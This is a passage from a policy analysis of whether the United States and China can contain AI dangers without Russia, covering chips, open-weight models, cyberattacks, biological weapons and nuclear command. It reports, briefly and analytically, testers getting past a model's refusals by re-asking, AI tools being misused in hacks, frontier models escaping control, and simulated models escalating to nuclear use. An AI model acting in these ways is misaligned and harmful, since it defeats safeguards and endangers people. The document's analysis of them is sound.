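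In *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes a further motive, a belief in Washington that multilateral bodies dilute American influence and that cooperation simply helps China. He replies that rules tend to last once states have settled on them, so a country that stays away may have to live with rules that others wrote. He urges the United States to use its G20 presidency to return to the discussion.

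The complaint about control is weak against the present UN bodies, because the panel makes no recommendations and the Dialogue cannot regulate American companies. But Washington may be worried about what these bodies could become, which is more reasonable. If the UN acquired powers over frontier AI, the United States would have one vote in the General Assembly, like every other member, while most of the regulated companies would be American. A regulator that needed the agreement of 193 governments would also struggle to keep up with models that improve every few months.

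The evidence since Komaitis gave his warning is mixed. The United States returned to the G20 and persuaded both China and Russia to endorse its principles, so it could still shape a common text after staying away from Johannesburg. But the UN panel went ahead over its objection, and WAICO gained 38 members without it. Those institutions still have no access to American laboratories, though, unless Washington or the companies grant it.

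## Which dangers could the United States and China contain by themselves?

Leaving military uses aside, the loss of control of a frontier model is the one major danger that the United States and China could contain largely by themselves, and only while nobody else can build or steal such a model. They could also delay AI help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, probably by months, by agreeing not to publish certain models. They could do very little about mass deception, because the tools for it are already widely available.

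These answers depend on how far behind other countries are, and on how easily they can use a capability that they did not build.

### Russia's models and chips

Russia's leading models are GigaChat, from the state-owned bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT, from the internet company Yandex. In August 2026 the newest versions were GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and YandexGPT Pro 5.1, according to *消失的大国* (2026) ("The vanished great power"), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng.

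Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sberbank, said in October that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and about 12 months behind the best American ones (Vesti's *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, 2026). In November Russia's digital ministry estimated a lag of six to 12 months behind foreign models (Profile's *Шадаев заявил о "супердинамике" внедрения ИИ в России*, 2026). Frolov's figures imply a gap of about six months between Chinese and American models, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found. But Frolov and the ministry both have a stake in Russian AI, so Russian models are probably at least 12 months behind the best American ones.

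Frolov blames the lag mainly on limited access to advanced chips. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, agrees and fears that the lag will persist. He said that the winner is now whoever can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a great deal of compute (Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*, 2026). Speakers at a Russian security conference in September expected the gap with the United States and China to widen for the same reason (BFM's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»*, 2026).

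Russia's best-known supercomputers all predate the main sanctions and rely on Nvidia's A100 and V100 chips, which are several generations old. The most powerful, Yandex's Chervonenkis, has dropped below 100th place in the TOP500 world ranking, according to the ifeng article. Russia's own factories cannot make replacements for these chips. According to Huxiu's summary of the same article, Russia mass-produces chips at 90 to 180 nanometres, a level leading chipmakers passed some twenty years ago.

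Yandex built its Chervonenkis supercomputer with 1,592 A100 chips. If they ran at 40% of their rated speed, a typical figure for training, they would perform about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The table shows roughly how long Chervonenkis would take to train three models at that speed, based on Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each one.

| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Time on Chervonenkis |
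|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China, December 2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| GPT-5 (United States, August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 10 years |
| Grok 4 (United States, July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 80 years |

Epoch AI labels its figures for the two American models speculative. Russia also has other machines, and its companies have bought some chips through third countries, so its real capacity is larger than the calculation assumes. But the calculation also leaves out the computing needed for all the experiments before a final training run. It suggests that Russia could train something like a good 2025 Chinese open-weight model, but would need many times more chips to train an American frontier model.

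Sanctions hurt Russia so much because it relied on foreign vendors, which received roughly 90% of what Russian customers spent on IT infrastructure in 2014, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), the economist Aleksei Kiselev blames Russia's position on emigration, weak property rights and courts that cannot protect a business from the state, as well as a lack of chips. Kiselev's example is Nebius, which Yandex's founder set up in the Netherlands and which won a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI compute. If Kiselev is right, Russia would not soon reach the frontier even if a peace settlement ended the sanctions.

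Russian companies are turning to foreign open-weight models. Customers of the cloud provider MTS used 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). On the Russian company Yandex's platform, Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 21.2% of tokens, DeepSeek's for 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS for 7.5%. Models from the United States and China therefore accounted for at least 42% of the platform's tokens. Yandex also used Qwen's weights as the starting point for one version of YandexGPT.

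To reduce this dependence, the Russian government plans to register at least two "sovereign" models in the spring of 2027 and give them priority in schools, hospitals, government and critical infrastructure, Profile reported in late November. But GigaChat is a poor measure of the danger from Russia, because a Russian hacker can download the best Chinese model on the day its developer publishes it.

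### Other states with chips, laboratories or hackers

Some countries could reach the frontier sooner than Russia because they can buy chips legally. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. On the same assumptions as before, either company's full allotment would provide enough computing power to repeat a training run the size of GPT-5's within about a month. Neither company has trained a frontier model so far, because that also takes experienced researchers and a lot of unpublished know-how, but both can afford to hire such researchers.

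France has the researchers, but its leading developer, Mistral, has far less compute than the American companies. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. Britain hosts the headquarters of Google DeepMind, a frontier laboratory owned by an American company. A US–China limit would cover that laboratory only if it also applied to companies' work abroad. India has many engineers, and its national programme had gathered about 38,000 subsidised chips by late 2025. It shares them among many users, and Indian models have been much smaller than frontier ones.

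North Korea and Iran have capable hackers but no known compute or models close to the frontier. According to Kiselev, Iran's technology companies boomed under sanctions in the 2010s until members of the elite expropriated them. But neither country needs a frontier laboratory to benefit from AI. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other government-backed hackers it tracked. Google can close their accounts, but nobody can cut off users who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

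### What publishing the weights changes

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers who publish a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse or ban users. A model's own refusals offer little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in the institute's tests, the testers asked again a few times.

Cost is not much of an obstacle either. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress.

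A limit on who may use a closed model therefore works only until somebody publishes an equivalent open model. In 2026 that took roughly half a year, with no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of open models' average lag in general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. UK AISI found that their lag in cyber skills had shrunk to between four and seven months, from between six and 10 through most of 2025.

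Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number hides large differences between capabilities. In UK AISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven on long simulated attacks, which matter more if the worry is a model that can break into a company without human help. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

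UK AISI calls the lag "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar ones. A US–China rule on releases could lengthen this period. For example, the two governments could agree to make developers withhold the weights of models above a certain level of cyber skill until software makers have had six more months to prepare.

If all American and Chinese developers stopped publishing open-weight models, the benefit would be limited because developers in other countries could still publish theirs. Frolov said that Sberbank favours openness in developing its models and sees it as a way to influence the world market. If the best open-weight models then came from Russia and were 12 months behind the frontier, the lag would be five to eight months longer than the present four to seven. The gain would be smaller if Mistral is closer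 to the frontier than Sberbank. It could be larger because Russian developers who build on Chinese weights would have less to build on.

Five to eight months would be a useful gain for a rule that only the United States and China need to sign. A hospital might take that long to replace an old system. Russia would not have to consent, because the rule would limit what Russians can download. The rule could not recall models that are already public, and hardware stops being much of a barrier after about a year. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

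Open models also help defenders, who would lose some of that help under a restriction. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models breached its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This objection is a good argument for delaying the most dangerous releases but a weak one for banning open models in general, because most add little to an attacker's abilities.

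Neither government has made much progress on this. As of August, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly did not cover open models.

### Loss of control of a frontier model

Today only a handful of companies could lose control of a frontier model, and nearly all of them are American. If both governments enforced a limit on how far their companies could train models, nobody else could soon pass it. Russia would need vastly more chips. French and Gulf developers would have to build a better model than any in existence, without American or Chinese work to copy.

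This could change within two years. Suppose that models become hard to control at a level American companies would reach in the middle of 2027. If nobody held back and the present lags continued, open-weight models would reach that level around the end of 2027 and Russian models in the middle of 2028. If the United States and China stopped just short of it, other countries would have no model at that level to learn from. The state most likely to reach it alone would then be one that had spent the two years collecting chips and hiring researchers, which describes the UAE and Saudi Arabia better than Russia.

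Restraint by the two states would therefore prevent this danger at first but later only delay it. Restraint could fail sooner through theft, because a model's weights fit on a few hard drives and Russian intelligence has decades of experience stealing secrets. An agreement that limited training but ignored laboratory security would leave open Russia's cheapest route to the frontier.

A published model that is too weak to threaten humanity can still do damage if somebody lets it act without supervision. The United States and China cannot prevent that, since anyone with the hardware can run the model this way. For now, the damage would resemble that of an ordinary cyberattack.

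### AI-assisted cyberattack

Any state or competent criminal group can now use AI to attack computers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty targets. Claude is a closed American model, so Anthropic could detect the group and ban its accounts. If the group had used an equally capable open model, the developer could not have done either.

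An American proposal before the September talks was to ask laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked attacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). This would help with closed models, because the companies can see how customers use them, but it would not reveal what a group in Moscow or Pyongyang does with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3.

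Strong cyber forces were dangerous even without AI. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine around the world and destroyed data on company networks. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. The effect of a limit on AI therefore depends on how much AI adds to the abilities such groups already have.

### What the Binance theft shows

The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026 is a good test, because it was enormous and the company published an account of it within a week. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, as Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports. North Korea denies it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the attack went as follows:

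1. In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool that he had found through a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were.
2. In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, heard from a supposed project director at a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with the "chief executive", he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
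3. On October 20 the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and others.

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said in response to the theft that AI was making hacking "so much easier" (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*). The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook thought the hackers had probably used AI tools, but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed it (Lee, 2026, *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*).

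The security executive Ori Segal disagrees, arguing in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the novelty was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps were a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. A disposable virtual machine, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, would have defeated the fake coding test at no cost.

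Segal's account, which lists the steps of the attack, fits the published facts better than Zhao's remark does. The hackers could still have used AI to write the recruiter's messages or to alter a face on the video call, even though the attack did not require it. Binance's account leaves unclear whether they did. But North Korean hackers used similar methods to steal about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, so they did not need the models of 2026 to rob an exchange.

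AI could help thieves more in the future by saving labour. The Binance operation took five months of patient work on a few people. Lee recounts a case that Google described in September, in which an attacker already inside a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. If a group could prepare fake companies and interviews at that pace, it could pursue hundreds of engineers at once. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to "turbocharge" thefts of this kind soon, which is plausible, though the Binance case is weak evidence for it.

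A US–China limit on AI models would probably not have stopped the theft. Other measures might have hindered it, and some of them involve Russia. American officials have said for years that North Korea's overseas IT workers, who raise money for their government and sometimes help its hackers, live mainly in China and Russia. China could act against those on its territory without an AI agreement, but they could move to Russia. Recovering the money also took help from outside the two governments. By November 3, cryptocurrency companies and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen money.

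Restraint by the United States and China would leave attackers' present cyber abilities unchanged and delay better ones by some months. The delay would most help defenders who use the time to prepare, but it would help little against a group like TraderTraitor, which succeeds by deceiving employees.

### Help with biological weapons

An AI model can help someone make a biological weapon by explaining published methods, suggesting an approach and working out why an experiment failed. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for its best model because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with only basic scientific training. These include filters that block dangerous answers, a protection that is lost when a developer publishes a model's weights. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) makes the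 same point about biological capabilities as it does about cyber capabilities.

A biological attack takes more than knowledge. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet it failed to kill anyone with anthrax, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain. A better adviser might have caught that mistake, but could not have grown or spread the bacteria. So AI today probably most helps people who already have a laboratory and some skill.

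Governments with weapons programmes gain less from AI, because a state with its own specialists does not depend on a chatbot. The United States accuses both Russia and North Korea of having offensive biological programmes, which Russia denies. Over the next two years, small groups would gain more if open-weight models become good enough to guide a beginner through laboratory work.

A US–China rule on publishing models would be more valuable against biological threats than against cyberattacks. A company can repair software in days after an attack, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, and a single release of a pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. But a single permissive country could undo the rule, so it would delay the danger only for as long as models published in other countries stayed below the dangerous level. To prevent the danger, every state whose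 developers could reach that level would have to join, including France and eventually Russia.

Governments can also protect themselves at a later step, when someone orders DNA. The companies that make it can check whether the order includes part of a dangerous virus. Many of the largest suppliers are American or Chinese, so the two governments could cover much of the market by requiring such checks. But a determined buyer would look for a supplier elsewhere, so this too requires many states to act.

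### Mass deception

Almost anyone can already produce convincing false text, pictures and voices. Some of the models that make them have been public since 2022 and run on ordinary computers, so restraint by the United States and China would do little to reduce this danger, now or in two years.

Russia has long experience of covert influence campaigns. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five such operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models, and that the models had not significantly increased the audience of any of them. This suggests that finding people who would read and believe the content was harder for these operations than making it.

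American and Chinese companies own most of the largest social networks, which gives the two governments one useful means of controlling influence campaigns. They could require these companies to remove fake accounts and label AI-made material, as China has done at home since September 2025. But the two governments disagree sharply about what counts as deception or political speech, and neither country's companies own Telegram or VK, which many Russians use. Russia would be unlikely to give up influence campaigns under an agreement about AI, because it ran them before it had AI and could continue without it.

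### Whose participation is needed?

The table compares the four dangers, and its entries for 2028 assume that the present lags roughly continue. "Restraint" means enforced limits on training in the case of loss of control, and enforced limits on publishing dangerous models in the case of the other three dangers.

| Danger | Who could cause it in late 2026 | Who could by late 2028 | Effect of US–China restraint | Other states needed |
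|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of a frontier model | A few American companies, and soon Chinese ones | Possibly French or Gulf developers; Russia if it steals weights or obtains many more chips | Prevents it at first, later delays it | At first none, if the limits cover companies' work abroad; later France, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and any other state with enough chips |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Any state or skilled criminal group, including Russia, North Korea and Iran | The same groups with better models, and less skilled ones | Leaves present tools unchanged, delays better ones by months | Russia and other states that shelter hackers; France and others that publish strong models |
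| Help with biological weapons | Mainly people with laboratory skills | Possibly small groups with little training | Delays it | Every state whose developers can publish a dangerous model or whose companies sell made-to-order DNA |
| Mass deception | Almost anyone | Almost anyone, more cheaply | Leaves it largely unchanged | Russia, Iran and other states that run campaigns; states that host large platforms |

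## Can limits on military and nuclear AI work without Russia?

Limits on nuclear AI can do some good without Russia, because a state that keeps people in charge of its own warheads lowers the risk of an accidental launch even if other states do not. Limits on battlefield AI are much weaker without Russia, which already uses AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. The United States and China have made only brief, unenforceable pledges on these subjects. The declaration their presidents issued with Vladimir Putin in November 2026 does not mention AI.

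### From warning to launch

A country could use AI in its nuclear forces well before anyone decides to fire. Warning systems use satellites and radar to look for incoming missiles, and AI could sort real missiles from noise. In planning, it could suggest targets and predict how an enemy would respond. In command, it could help relay orders to the forces or, in the extreme case, issue the orders itself.

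The main attraction of using AI in nuclear command is speed. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. Once officers have detected, checked and reported an attack, a president may have ten minutes or less to respond. AI could give leaders more time by checking sensor data faster. But if it can also prepare a counterattack in seconds, advisers may press the president to decide as quickly. A rival that fears this speed may also put its own forces on higher alert.

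AI could also mislead commanders. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, called it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. A modern AI system might report a false attack with as much confidence, because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack and engineers can train it only on simulated ones. An officer who had seen the system be right a thousand times would also find it harder to overrule.

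Psychologists call this excessive trust "automation bias". During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British jet and an American one for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The crews had only moments to question the system's identification of each target.

Language models could also give bad advice. In a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five models ran simulated countries in a series of crises. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, so the experiment is better evidence that such failures are possible than of how often they would happen today.

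The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear command long before modern AI. Its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", entered service in 1985. Once leaders switch it on in a crisis, the system monitors for signs of nuclear explosions and checks whether those leaders can still be reached. If they cannot, a small crew in a bunker can order the surviving missiles to launch. By most accounts, people make the final decision to launch. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

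### Why Russia matters here

Russia trails in AI but has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. The table gives estimates for January 2025 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| | All warheads | Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,459 | 1,718 |
| United States | 5,177 | 1,770 |
| China | 600 | 24 |

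The Russian and American warhead totals change slowly. China's is growing faster, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI estimated that about 2,100 warheads were on missiles ready to launch at short notice, and nearly all of them were Russian or American. New START, the last treaty that limited those two arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Russia's shortage of chips is unlikely to stop it from building some kinds of military AI. A program that sorts radar signals, for example, is far smaller than a frontier model, and Russian engineers could train one on the hardware they have.

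Russia is also the largest nuclear power that has not pledged to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made that commitment in 2022. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to match it, and China did so that November. The other nuclear states without such a pledge are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Russia owns about 92% of the five countries' combined warheads.

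### What Biden, Trump and Xi promised

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The statement covers only the decision, not the warning or the plans that lead to it. A president could therefore order a launch because of a false alarm from an AI system without violating the statement.

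The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 appears to be broader. According to AsiaOne, Bessent described an agreement that people should always be "involved" when SI makes a military decision of any kind. He added that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that chose by itself to attack a single tank would break the first standard but probably not the second. Later in the interview, Bessent spoke only of a "major military operation". He also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

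The Chinese accounts do not confirm this pledge. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account doesn't mention them either. It lists "super intelligence" among the subjects on which Trump wanted more cooperation, and the only agreement it describes is to draw up an action plan for US–China relations.

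Bessent may still be right. Governments leave a great deal out of such accounts, and what he described fits both Xi's general remark and the Lima statement. But the only source for the pledge is one American official, who runs the Treasury and commands no forces, and there is no published text for Chinese officers to follow.

The governments have also not explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If an AI system picked 500 targets and an officer approved the whole list in a minute, a human would be "involved", though nobody would have properly judged any of the targets. It is also unclear whether "SI" includes the simple image-recognition software in a missile. When a journalist asked about the American term in September, China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the wording and that countries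 could discuss the matter further, according to Xinhua.

Even with better definitions, compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between software that advises an officer and software that acts for him may be a single setting, which technicians could change soon after an inspection. Nuclear powers are also unlikely to show foreigners their command software, because anyone who understood it could look for ways to block or fake a launch order.

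The two militaries have a forum where they could work on the definitions. *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026), from China's Ministry of National Defense, reports that their working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and misjudgment. The ministry did not mention AI, but officers who handle crises are better placed than finance officials to decide what counts as a major action.

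### The Shenzhen summit

A limit that included Russia briefly seemed possible in November. On November 11, Hong Kong's South China Morning Post reported that American, Chinese and Russian negotiators were discussing how to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals before their presidents met. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons were by then largely off the agenda. China wanted Russia and the United States to discuss the war directly, and it regarded Korean security as a matter for Pyongyang and Washington. The negotiators then concentrated on subjects where agreement looked possible.

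Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) cites a newspaper's unnamed sources, one of whom singled out the role of AI in nuclear command and control. According to these sources, the working groups also discussed AI in other important weapons and a possible joint statement against nuclear war.

AI may have appealed to China as a topic for talks partly because limiting it would not require China to give up any warheads. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) reports that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but China opposed putting it on the agenda.

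Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19. It was the first time the leaders of the three countries had met face to face, according to China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). They issued a short declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. It has four points:

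1. The three countries are committed to reforming the UN so that it can respond better to global challenges.
2. They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
3. The International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
4. A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

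The White House also published the declaration, as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Putin said afterwards that the three had talked about AI, but the declaration does not mention it. The negotiators may have run out of time or disagreed about terms, or the newspaper's sources may have exaggerated how close they were. The statement against nuclear war was easier to agree on because its wording already existed. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) traces it to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and notes that the new declaration sets out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing risks.

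Trump's remarks to Fox News that morning suggest how hard those steps would be. He said China would stop building nuclear weapons only if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing". That would be more than half of the roughly 3,700 American warheads that are not retired. In a more hopeful sign, Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

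The promised dialogue has made little visible progress. On November 20, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds for a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or among all three, according to Kommersant. But he said the summit might bring detailed work closer. On November 25, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would keep working on what the leaders had discussed, but no three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, according to Life.ru.

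Ryabkov did not quite contradict the declaration, because states can discuss how to avoid accidents without negotiating limits on weapons. AI in nuclear command would fit that kind of dialogue well. But earlier talks of this sort have been fragile. China broke off its talks with Washington in a dispute over Taiwan, and the Arms Control Association notes that Washington broke off its dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine.

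### Autonomous weapons

Russia resists new international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. At UN talks in Geneva, its diplomats argue that existing laws of war are enough. They accept that humans should stay in control but want each state to decide how.

The war in Ukraine gives Russia a strong reason to resist limits on military AI. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, which creates a steady demand for drones that can recognise a target by themselves and finish an attack after losing contact. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets with the help of AI. It ran on a small Nvidia computing module mounted on a Chinese board. Ukraine has an interest in emphasising the threat, but parts recovered from wreckage are fairly good evidence.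 Export controls have not stopped Russia from getting such modules for its drones, although they do prevent it from training a frontier model.

Ukraine is also adding AI to its drones, and both sides use drones in large numbers. Kommersant carried a report on November 11 that air defences had shot down 627 drones over Russia in one night. A rule that an operator must approve every strike would be a heavy burden in a war on this scale, and each army would suspect the other of ignoring it.

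Governments outside the war have also struggled to agree on common rules. Officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 for the third summit on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). The draft declaration had 20 points, including human oversight of weapons, clear chains of command and training for the people who use military AI. Only 35 countries signed it, even though it was not binding, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. About 60 countries had endorsed the previous summit's text in 2024.

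Delegates blamed uncertainty about the transatlantic alliance and the fear of losing a military edge. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible use but worry about falling behind. He named Russia and China as the countries moving fast. Russia was not invited to the first two REAIM summits because of the war, so it had no part in writing their texts, even though its weapons worried many of the participants.

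The table shows how the three powers have acted on the main texts. The figures in brackets are votes for and against in the UN General Assembly.

| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 (152–4) | For | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Not invited |
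| Lima statement on nuclear use, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Took no part |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2024 (166–3) | For | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 (164–6) | Against | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 (118–9) | Against | Did not vote against | Against |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

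Russia's position has been consistent, but the American position has changed. The United States supported the resolutions on autonomous weapons under Biden, then voted with Russia against the next one under Trump. Russia therefore stands out less than it did in 2023.

A government can vote against the resolution on nuclear command and still want humans to control missile launches. The United States opposed it, although American law states a policy of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Britain and France also voted against it, despite having pledged to keep humans in control. Nuclear powers generally dislike letting other states set rules for their command systems, so Russia's vote is weak evidence about whether it would accept a pledge written by nuclear powers.

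### Is a pledge between two states worth having?

A US–China pledge on nuclear use has some value even without Russia, because keeping it is in each state's own interest. No leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake. The pledge is easy to keep but changes little, like the minor precaution in the ten-state example.

The pledge could help most in a crisis, such as one over Taiwan. If Chinese commanders believed that American forces could launch automatically, they would have a reason to act early. A promise of human control might make them less afraid, but they could not check it, so whether they believed it would depend on what else they knew about American forces.

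Russia affects that promise without being part of it. The United States monitors both Russia and China with a single nuclear command system. If Washington keeps people in charge of that system because it promised China, Russia is safer too. But if American planners came to fear a sudden Russian strike on US leaders and automated part of their response, China would face the same automated system. China therefore has its own reason to want a Russian pledge.

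A two-state pledge on battlefield weapons is much less likely to last. Human approval takes time, and an army that insists on it may lose to one that does not. American forces have to prepare for war with Russia as well as China, and a promise to Beijing is unlikely to make them use slower drones against Russia. The Trump–Xi understanding might survive if it covers only "major" actions, but it would then leave out most of the autonomous weapons that armies use.

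### Would a three-way pledge be more than words?

Russia could probably accept a general promise of human control over nuclear use. Its official nuclear doctrine already reserves the decision for the president, and signing alongside the United States and China would give the Kremlin the recognition it seems to want. Britain and France have already made the commitment, so Sun Chenghao's proposal to extend the Lima statement to Britain, France and Russia would mainly require persuading Russia.

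Declarations of this kind have a poor record when nothing else supports them. In January 2022, Russia joined the other four recognised nuclear powers in declaring that a nuclear war must never be fought. It invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and within days Putin used the threat of nuclear war by ordering his nuclear forces onto a special alert.

A three-way pledge would need more specific terms to change how nuclear forces operate. The three governments could promise that no AI system can give a launch order, and that people will check any warning against a second, independent kind of sensor before asking a leader to respond. They could also promise not to use AI agents to break into one another's nuclear command networks, where even an intrusion meant for spying could look like preparation for an attack.

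Russia's existing weapons would make some of these terms awkward. Russia would have to explain how Perimeter is consistent with a promise of human control, but it may prefer to keep the way Perimeter works vague because uncertainty helps deter an attack. It has also tested Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean by itself. A person would order the launch, but the weapon might then travel for days, and it is unclear whether anyone could call it back.

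The three governments could not verify most of these promises, but they could see whether the others kept a promise to share information. Each could agree to tell the others when a fault in its warning system had raised the alert level of its forces, and to explain what happened. Russia already exchanges notices of missile launches with the United States and with China under separate agreements, so its officers have practice in sharing such information. A state could still hide a false alarm, but regular notices and meetings between the officers who send them would give each side some basis for judging the others' honesty.

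Even a good three-way agreement would leave out several nuclear states, including India and Pakistan. These two have only about 350 warheads between them, but a missile could fly from one to the other in under ten minutes, so their commanders may be more tempted than any others to let a machine judge whether an attack is real. In Global Times' *Historic China-Russia-US summit helps lay the groundwork for global stability* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University welcomes the Shenzhen meeting but argues that coordination among major powers is not enough and international bodies must also play a part.

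## Could the parties detect dangerous AI development elsewhere?

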